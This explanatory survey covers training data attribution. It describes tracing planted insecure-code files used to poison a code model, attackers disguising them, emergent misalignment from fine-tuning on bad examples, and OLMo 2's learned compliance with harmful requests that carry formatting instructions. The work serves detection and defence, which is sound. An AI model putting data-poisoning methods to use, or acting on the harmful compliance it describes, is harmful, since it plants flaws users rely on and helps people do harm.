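Gao and colleagues tested eight published attacks with three kinds of security flaw. They fine-tuned CodeGen, an open code model, on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 planted ones. The tracing method CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files in every case, while the ten alternatives usually missed more than half. After they removed the files it traced, the attacks succeeded on at most 3% of the target prompts. An investigation took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

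The false-positive rate rounds to zero, but it makes CodeTracer look more reliable than it is because clean files are so common. In one case, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.05%. There were only 20 planted files to find, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Some of these may contain the same flaw by accident, since ordinary programmers also write insecure code. Deleting them may do no harm, but a flag alone is poor evidence that a file's author was an attacker.

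These results also don't show that search is better than gradient-based attribution, because Gao and colleagues didn't test gradient methods. They argued that companies don't store gradients during training, but influence functions can recompute gradients from the finished model and the stored files, and 80,000 files is a manageable number. Most of the alternatives they did test were designed for other tasks, such as finding which document in a prompt led to an answer.

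CodeTracer still worked when attackers tried to disguise the planted code so the search would miss it or to mislead the language model's judgment, though the team tested this for only one of the three flaws. Someone could get harmless files blamed by reporting a made-up bad suggestion, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review the reports.

The method works because the planted files contain the same flaw as the model's suggestion. If training examples caused a behavior without resembling it, the search in the second step would probably miss them, and the judge in the third step would have no basis for flagging them.

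## Training data behind unsafe behavior

A model that trains on a narrow set of bad examples can start to behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can have the same effect. Harmless versions of the same datasets don't cause comparable misalignment, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it. One theory is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters in earlier training, and the bad examples strengthen a malicious one.

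The code examples don't resemble the harmful answers they lead to, so a search like CodeTracer's would probably miss them.

### A trait as the query

Attributing a broad trait also differs from attributing one answer, because any single answer contains much that is unrelated to the trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that recommended violence when asked about revenge. Its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The training examples with the highest ordinary influence scores for this answer were about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food.

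One solution is to contrast many good and bad answers. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had a language model score how harmful each answer was. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question. Features that good and bad answers share, such as being written in English, then largely cancel out.

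Kowal and colleagues' method, *Concept Influence*, instead measures the trait inside the model. It assumes that a trait such as "evil" corresponds to a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations at some layer. If $a(q;\theta)$ is the activation vector for a test input, the strength of the trait is $f_v = v^\top a(q;\theta)$. This replaces the loss on a particular answer in the influence formula:

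$$\mathcal{I}_v(k)=-\nabla f_v^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta).$$

A positive score means that extra weight on example $k$ would strengthen the trait. For the revenge question, the top examples now involved oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

### From influence to projection

Concept Influence still needs a gradient for every training example. Kowal and colleagues derive two faster scores by simplifying the formula step by step:

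1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves $-\nabla f_v^\top\nabla\ell(z_k)$.
2. Let $J_q$ and $J_k$ be the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters, for the test input and the training example. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, the score is $-v^\top J_q J_k^\top g_k$.
3. Replace $J_qJ_k^\top$ with the identity matrix too, which leaves $-v^\top g_k$. The test input has now dropped out.
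4. The vector $-g_k$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer $y_k$ more likely. Estimate it by the difference between the activations for $y_k$ and for the answer $y_k'$ that the model would give by itself. The result is the *projection difference*, $v^\top[a(x_k,y_k)-a(x_k,y_k')]$.
5. Drop the model's own answer, which leaves the *vector filter*, $v^\top a(x_k,y_k)$.

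The last step removes the comparison with what the model already does. Suppose a summary of a crime novel scores 3.0 on the "evil" direction, and the model's own summary would score 2.9. A piece of bad medical advice scores 1.2, and the model's own advice would score −0.8. The vector filter ranks the summary higher (3.0 against 1.2), although training on it would teach the model almost nothing about the trait. The projection difference, which subtracts the model's own score, ranks the medical advice higher (2.0 against 0.1).

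Kowal and colleagues describe these scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but the derivation doesn't bound their error. The third step is especially drastic because $J_qJ_k^\top$ measures how much a training step on one text changes the activations on another.

### Filtering and retraining

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or math solutions with mistakes. They removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a language model judge how evil or sycophantic the retrained models were.

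Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the trait in every setting, and Concept Influence consistently worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the model trained on the whole dataset had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on the selected examples raised the score to about ten times that.

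The fast scores worked well when the bad examples were close to the trait, as with opinions and medical advice. They worked much less well on the math mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so the model's activations on it may be a poor predictor of how training on it will change the model's behavior.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 1,161 with influence functions, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The vector filter was 20.4 times as fast as influence functions, even without counting the time the gradient methods need to prepare the inverse Hessian.

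On real data, the simplest scoring method did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. This raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score, with an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may partly come from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

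### When every example is bad

When half of a dataset is harmless, an attribution method can succeed just by telling good examples from bad ones. Paulo and colleagues used datasets made up entirely of bad advice about careers, cars or education. After training on the career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each result is an average over 12 training runs.

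The ranking was informative in the middle as well as at the extremes. When the team trained on separate tenths of the data, the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, was less useful for filtering than the ranking, so an example's influence depends on more than how harmful it looks.

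Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made some examples more influential. A language model rated the examples on qualities such as subtlety, potential for harm and the user's vulnerability. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the relationship was moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. Some examples may be more influential because they teach the narrow task better. After training on the least influential 20% of examples, the model gave bad advice on the original topic slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

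The rankings also depended on the model. Influence scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other topics. Scores from other models could still guide filtering for OLMo, but usually less well than OLMo's own scores. A developer therefore can't rely on a list of dangerous examples computed with someone else's model.

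Filtering also worked poorly here. Training on a random 5% of the career advice made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full dataset did, so the 80% left after filtering could easily teach misalignment.

### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

The experiments above used datasets built to cause harm. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a problem that arose by accident in OLMo 2. Its developers had trained it on 378,341 pairs of answers with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Before this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model refused nearly all the harmful requests in the test. Afterward, it complied about 7% of the time when the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Safety tests that use harmful requests without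 such instructions would miss this.

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared activations in the model from before DPO:

1. Take 150 requests that trigger the behavior. For each, subtract the average activations for a harmless answer from those for a harmful one. The mean of these differences is the *probe vector*.
2. For each training pair, subtract the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one.
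3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the probe vector.

In a check, adding the probe vector to the earlier model's activations raised compliance from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a formatting instruction but hardly changed it on those without one.

They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, and repeated the DPO training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on 120 test requests, which was 7.63% with the original data.

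| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity rated by a language model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Probe vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

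With the probe vector, removing 30,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 63%, and switching them cut harmful answers by 78%. But the probe was not the best method at every size, and some of the differences may be noise. Removing random pairs gave rates of harmful answers between 6.67% and 8.18%, a wider range than the gap between the probe and the toxicity ratings at 30,000 removals. The probe has a clearer advantage in cost, since ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the toxicity ratings.

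Switching random pairs also cut harmful answers by about a third, so part of the 78% reduction doesn't depend on finding the right pairs. Switching 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe also lowered accuracy on math problems from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised refusals of safe requests from 6.8% to 11.2%. Random switching had nearly the same side effects, while removing pairs did not lower math accuracy.

In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the accepted answer complied, and the rejected one refused. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the study from Goodfire, the company where Aranguri works, describes some of these requests, including one for a crude trading card about a real football player and one for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. Many of the requests came with detailed instructions on tone and format, which may be how the model learned to comply with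 harmful requests that include them.

The answers in the dataset came from 20 language models, and some supplied far more of the top-ranked pairs than others. Xiao and Aranguri used a variant of the probe method to identify the four worst sources. Removing all the data from those four reduced the rate of harmful answers to 1.17% without lowering math accuracy. The study tested only this behavior in one family of models, because few developers release the data and checkpoints needed for such work.

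### Deleting or rewriting examples

Switching a pair's labels shifts the balance of the training data more than removing the pair does, because the switched pair trains the model toward the opposite behavior. Suppose 600 examples train a model to comply with risky requests and 400 train it to refuse. Deleting 100 of the compliance examples lowers their share from 60% to 56%, while rewriting those 100 as refusals lowers it to 50%.

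In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reweighting training examples with rewriting them in ordinary fine-tuning. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. The main test was whether models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Across four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, deletion and extra weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting consistently increased or decreased the behavior as intended, and it usually worked better on the selected examples than on random ones.

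They also tested refusal of harmful requests on OLMo 2 7B. In the table, "helpful" examples are predicted to strengthen refusal if given more weight, and "harmful" examples are predicted to weaken it. Higher scores are better. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Change to the data | Jailbreak prompts | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
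| Delete "harmful" examples | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Double the weight of "helpful" examples | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Rewrite "harmful" examples as refusals | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Rewrite "helpful" examples as refusals | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |

Deletion and extra weight both slightly weakened refusal on the two harmful-request tests, when both should have strengthened it. Rewriting the "helpful" examples strengthened refusal but halved the XSTest score, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a serious increase in needless refusals. But the score on another set of harmless prompts rose, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

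Rewriting the examples worked, but this doesn't show that the originals caused the behavior. An influence score predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, and that prediction failed here. The scores were still useful for finding questions where a different answer would change the model most.

Filtering can also fail when no small group of examples is responsible for a behavior. For example, a model may have learned the habits of a chat assistant from conversations in its pretraining data, and almost any fine-tuning on assistant-style answers could then bring them out. In that case, removing the top-ranked fine-tuning examples would do little, even if the ranking were accurate.

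### Finding problems before and after training

A developer could also inspect the data before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to find features that differ systematically between accepted and rejected answers. Preference training is likely to strengthen or weaken these features. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that such predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what a model learned. Goodfire is building the method into a product, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

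The team applied the method to Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs. Training on Dolci made models more likely to answer harmful requests, and the team linked this to pairs in which the accepted answer went along with a fictional setting, such as a world without ethics. Correcting for those pairs restored the refusals and kept most of the gain in general performance. The same remedies only partly reduced made-up web links and flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions.

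Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in the training data to compare remedies. Removing individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness. Other remedies worked more consistently, including *inoculation prompting*, which adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts. The model can then learn the trait as a response to that request instead of as a general habit.

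One of the planted traits was a habit of mentioning goblins, based on a real case described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The habit was harmless, but the account shows how a developer traced a behavior through its own training process. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

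The investigators compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. During training, the use of these words also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. A word search then found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI believes that reusing model outputs as training data reinforced the habit.

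OpenAI's account describes comparisons and word searches but doesn't mention influence scores. Those methods suited a habit with an obvious keyword, which emergent misalignment lacks. Scoring only the fine-tuning examples could also have missed the original cause, which was a reward. OpenAI removed that reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding assistant's prompt to suppress mentions of goblins.

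## Image generators and payment to creators

When someone sells an AI-generated image, artists whose work was in the training data may want a share of the money. To calculate those shares, we would have to trace the image back to the training data. Most image generators are *diffusion models*, and it is hard even to define what attribution should measure for these models.

### From noise to an image

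To train a diffusion model, a developer adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a training image $x$ and has a network predict that noise. The noisy image at step $t$ and the training loss are

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \ell(x;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2.$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises, typically to 1,000. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at the highest step and removes some of the predicted noise at each step down to zero. A text prompt can guide the predictions.

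For a classifier, the behavior to attribute is usually a loss or a logit. The natural equivalent for an image generator is the probability of generating a particular image, but its gradient takes too much computation, so most methods use the denoising loss instead. Some training images may also account for the background and others for the object in front of it, and a single number for the whole image doesn't separate them.

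Diffusion models make it easier to test how certain training images affect an output, because two models trained on the same data tend to produce similar images from the same starting noise. A tester can retrain the model without those images, reuse the noise and compare the new picture with the original.

### Attribution at each denoising step

In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) attribute each denoising step separately. A partly denoised image could still turn into many different pictures, and they ask which training images make those pictures more or less likely.

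In one example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 generated a picture of a horse. The chance that the final picture would contain a horse rose sharply from step 650 to step 500. Horses began to appear among the most helpful training images around step 575, and after about step 500 they also appeared among the most harmful. By then the picture was almost certain to show a horse, so a training image of a truck had little effect, but one of a differently colored horse could still pull the result away from the final image.

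The scores come from TRAK, applied to the denoising loss on the model's current guess at the finished picture. Georgiev and colleagues tested them with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on CIFAR-10 and on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs. TRAK was the only method that predicted the effects of retraining at every stage, although comparing raw pixels worked about as well for the early steps on CIFAR-10. Removing the 200 to 1,000 highest-scoring images changed the results more than removing the most similar images did. But the method used 100 trained models for CIFAR-10 and 50 for MS COCO, and training that many would be impractical for a commercial generator.

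### A loss that should not work

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, attributed the finished image instead. They began by using TRAK with the gradient of the training loss, the obvious choice in theory. By chance, they found that several other functions worked better. One of them ignores the noise that the network is supposed to predict and measures only the size of its output:

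$$\ell_{\text{square}}(x;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2.$$

Training on this loss would only make the network output zero. Yet *D-TRAK*, the version of TRAK that uses this loss's gradient, had a higher LDS on every dataset. The table shows results for generated images, with gradients averaged over 100 noise levels. CLIP similarity compares images using features from a separate model.

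| Training data | CLIP similarity | Step-by-step TRAK | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.040 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.257 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 0.017 | 0.073 | 0.103 | 0.161 |
| ArtBench paintings, two styles | 0.087 | 0.114 | 0.200 | 0.265 |
| ArtBench paintings, five styles | 0.066 | 0.133 | 0.195 | 0.239 |

The step-by-step method is at a disadvantage here because its designers built it for partly denoised images.

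The gradients suggest a partial explanation:

$$\nabla\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta\big],\qquad \nabla\ell_{\text{square}}=\mathbb{E}\big[2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta\big].$$

If the true noise in one pixel is 1 and the network predicts 0.95, the training loss multiplies $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$ by −0.1 and the alternative loss multiplies it by 1.9. The training gradient shrinks as the prediction improves, as the cross-entropy gradient does for a token that a language model predicts confidently. Zheng and colleagues also suspect that the alternative loss keeps more of the information in $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$. When they varied the balance between $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon$ in the gradient, the balance that matches the training loss gave the worst scores. They have no satisfactory theory for this, so the only way to tell whether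 D-TRAK suits another model is to retrain and check.

*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) stays closer to theory. It uses K-FAC and EK-FAC to approximate the Gauss–Newton matrix, and treats earlier attribution methods for diffusion models as different choices within one general formula. The paper reports better results than existing methods on the LDS and on retraining without the top-ranked images. It also reports observations that current understanding of influence functions doesn't explain.

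### Unlearning the output

The methods above compute a gradient for every training image. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, avoid this by reversing the question. They make the model forget the generated image and see which training images it forgets as a result:

1. Raise the model's loss on the generated image $q$ with one or more steps of $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{n}F^{-1}\nabla\ell(q;\theta)$. The diagonal matrix $F$ approximates the curvature of the training loss, so the model changes least where a change would damage its other knowledge.
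2. Compute the loss on every training image before and after this change.
3. Rank the training images by how much their loss rose.

For a single small step, the rise for training image $k$ is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta),$$

which is an influence function with the opposite sign and a simplified Hessian. Swapping the roles of $q$ and $z_k$ doesn't change the result, and this is why the reversed question can answer the original one. With larger or repeated steps, the two may differ.

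The method changes only a small set of weights in the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. Wang and colleagues tested it on about 100,000 MS COCO images. For each query and each method, they removed the top-ranked images and retrained the model from scratch. They report that the retrained models were worse at reproducing the generated image when this method chose the images to remove than when other methods did.

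In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues adapt the idea to text. They make two copies of a language model, train one toward the generated text and the other away from it, and rank training passages by the absolute difference in loss between the copies. They tested the method on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on old books.

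After one training step on the top ten Wikipedia passages, the probability of the generated text changed by 78% on average. The change was 57% with passages chosen by BM25, and about 9% with either TrackStar or random passages. These figures give only the size of the change, so a passage that made the output less likely also counts as a success. In a check on four outputs from the book model, retraining without the top 20 to 100 passages raised the loss more than retraining without the passages other methods had chosen.

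Attribution methods for diffusion models often rank different training images highest. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) compared several methods' lists of top-ranked images and found that almost no two lists overlapped by more than 35%.

### Attribution decay

A single training image may also have too little effect for any method to detect. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) introduced a way to test this without retraining, and *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) used it on a large scale. Dai and Gifford train several diffusion models, each on a different part of the data, and average their predictions at every denoising step. To remove an image exactly, they switch off every model that trained on it.

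Each image trains a different combination of models, so deleting one image and the models it trained still leaves every other image with some influence. With four models and two per image, there are six possible pairs, enough for six images. If we delete the image that trained models 1 and 2, models 3 and 4 remain, and each of the other five images trained at least one of those. With 20 models and ten per image, there are 184,756 combinations, more than enough for the largest dataset in the study.

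For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford removed each training image in turn, generated the picture again from the same noise, and recorded the largest change, which they call the *counterfactual radius*. They measured it for 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius fell as the training set grew, a pattern they call *attribution decay*. This happened whether they compared the pictures by pixels or by a measure closer to meaning.

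The radius also fell when they removed all the images of one person (six ensembles) or all the work of one artist (two ensembles). The result for artists is the weakest. One of the artist ensembles trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000, and the two sets appear to come from different collections, so the type of picture may explain part of the difference.

Several checks support the general pattern. Deleting one image from a larger dataset removes a smaller share of the data, so Dai and Gifford divided a set of handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time. The radius still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. They found the same decline when they trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on digits to compare real leave-one-out retraining at 256 and 1,024 images.

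In the ensembles, however, deleting one image can switch off many models, and this alone can change the generated picture. The radius is therefore closer to an upper limit on the image's effect than to a measurement of it. Its decline may be partly due to greater agreement among models trained on more data.

### What attribution decay leaves open

The decay describes averages, so a model trained on a huge dataset can still copy a particular image. Dai and Gifford cite evidence that commercial-scale models, trained on about a billion images, produce near copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million. Their largest dataset was thousands of times smaller, so applying the trend to current generators means extrapolating a long way. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether large language models show the same decay.

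The data as a whole can have a large effect even if each image has a small one. Removing one of many similar paintings may change nothing, while removing all of them could make their style impossible to generate. Dai and Gifford suspect that this redundancy causes the decay. Dai makes a similar point in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), saying that with none of the artwork, the model would not exist.

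Attribution to larger groups may therefore still work. *GUDA*, for example, estimates the influence of a whole artistic style or type of object by making the model unlearn that group, which avoids retraining.

### Dividing the revenue from one image

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), Jiachen Wang, Zhun Deng and colleagues propose giving each copyright owner a Shapley share of the revenue. They define the utility of a group of owners as the log-probability of the output under a model trained only on that group's data. Junwei Deng and Jiaqi Ma suggested in 2023 that AI music services could divide revenue according to attribution scores, much as streaming services divide it according to how often people play each song.

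Suppose an image earns \$90. Ana and Ben paint in similar styles, and Cleo is a photographer. The table shows how much each person's work raises the log-probability of the image when that work is the only training data and when it is added to the other two people's work.

| Owner | Gain alone | Gain when added last | Shapley value | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2 | 4 | \$40 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 4 | \$40 |
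| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 1 | \$10 |

Payments proportional to leave-one-out effects would be \$36, \$36 and \$18, because Ana and Ben can partly replace each other. The payments also depend on the utility function. If we measured gains in probability instead of log-probability, Cleo's Shapley payment would rise to about \$21.50 for the same photographs and model.

Attribution decay affects the two rules differently. If 1,000 painters work in one style and any one of them is enough for the model to produce the image, they are like duplicates. Each painter then receives nothing under leave-one-out and 9 cents under the Shapley rule. But an equal split would also give each painter 9 cents, without any attribution.

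When contributions do differ, the scheme depends on measuring tiny shares. A typical share among 1,000 people is 0.1%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points could double a payment or cancel it. A painter could also still profit by copying her own work, and would receive 89 cents if she registered copies under nine other names.

The low overlap between rankings is a more immediate problem. If a fund divided its money equally among the 100 top-ranked images, switching to another method would usually move at least 65% of the money to different images. The contract would then have to specify the method, and each supplier would have a reason to argue for the one that earned them the most.

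### Payment by contribution, similarity or license

A scheme could also pay for resemblance to the output, or pay a fixed fee for permission to train.

| Basis for payment | What the payer must know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the output | How the output depends on each work | Methods disagree, and single effects may be too small to measure |
| Similarity to the output | Which works resemble it | A work can resemble the output without affecting it |
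| License to train | Which works the developer used | A fixed fee ignores how much each work contributed |

Dai and Gifford measured how often matching by similarity identifies the wrong work. They matched each generated picture with the closest training image, removed that image from the training data and generated the picture again. If the new picture still had the same closest match, the match could not have depended on training with that image. Random changes can also break a match, so they divided the share of matches that survived by the share that survived when they removed an unrelated image instead. For example, if 60% of matches survived removing the matched image and 80% survived removing an unrelated one, the *false attribution rate* would be 75%.

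This rate rose with the size of the training set. In the ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, one picture most resembled a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged. Similarity is therefore poor evidence of contribution. It may still be a reasonable basis for payment if the aim is to compensate artists for lost sales, since a close imitation can compete with an artist's work whichever training images produced it.

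*ProMark* (Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, 2024) adds invisible watermarks to the images before training, with a separate mark for each artist, style or other concept, and trains the model to reproduce the marks in its output. Someone can then read the mark in a generated image to decide whom to credit. This takes far less work than tracing influence afterward, but it can't help with models already trained on unmarked images. The mark also shows which concept the model associated with the image, but not necessarily how the image would have looked without that artist's work in the training data.

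A license requires only a record of the training data. Similarly, in the 2025 settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which concerned pirated books, Anthropic agreed to pay \$1.5 billion, or about \$3,000 per book, without anyone estimating how much each book had influenced its models. Licenses can also include attribution. In September 2025, the Swedish music-rights society STIM launched a license for AI companies that requires them to use software from the company Sureel to trace generated music back to the works that influenced it. Both sides of such a contract can agree to use an imperfect method. Attribution is harder to use in a lawsuit, because the losing side never agreed to the method.

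### Attribution as evidence of copying

In the United States, plaintiffs who lack direct evidence of copying usually show that the defendant had access to their work and that the result is similar. Dai and Gifford argue that a small counterfactual radius, which means that the output would have been much the same without the work, seems to refute access. This argument is weak when training records list the work, because the developer plainly had access to it.

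The argument would also favor developers who copied the most. Dai acknowledges this irony in Yavuz's column, and Yavuz points out that a company could still be liable for how it trained the model, even if nobody can trace a particular output.

Courts have so far relied on other evidence. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court found the texts too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. The same month, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, finding that the model did not store the photographs.

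Several artists sued in California in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, and in August 2024 a judge allowed their main copyright claims to proceed. At that stage the artists needed only plausible allegations, so the judge did not decide what would prove copying.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that reliable attribution would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. He expects courts to need other methods, since attribution will probably fail for the most interesting models. Gifford suggests that developers redesign their models to show that their outputs don't derive from any one person or item. A developer could do this by generating pictures until one had a small enough radius. That would be useful evidence in a dispute over a single picture, but it wouldn't settle whether the developer needed permission to train on the artists' work.
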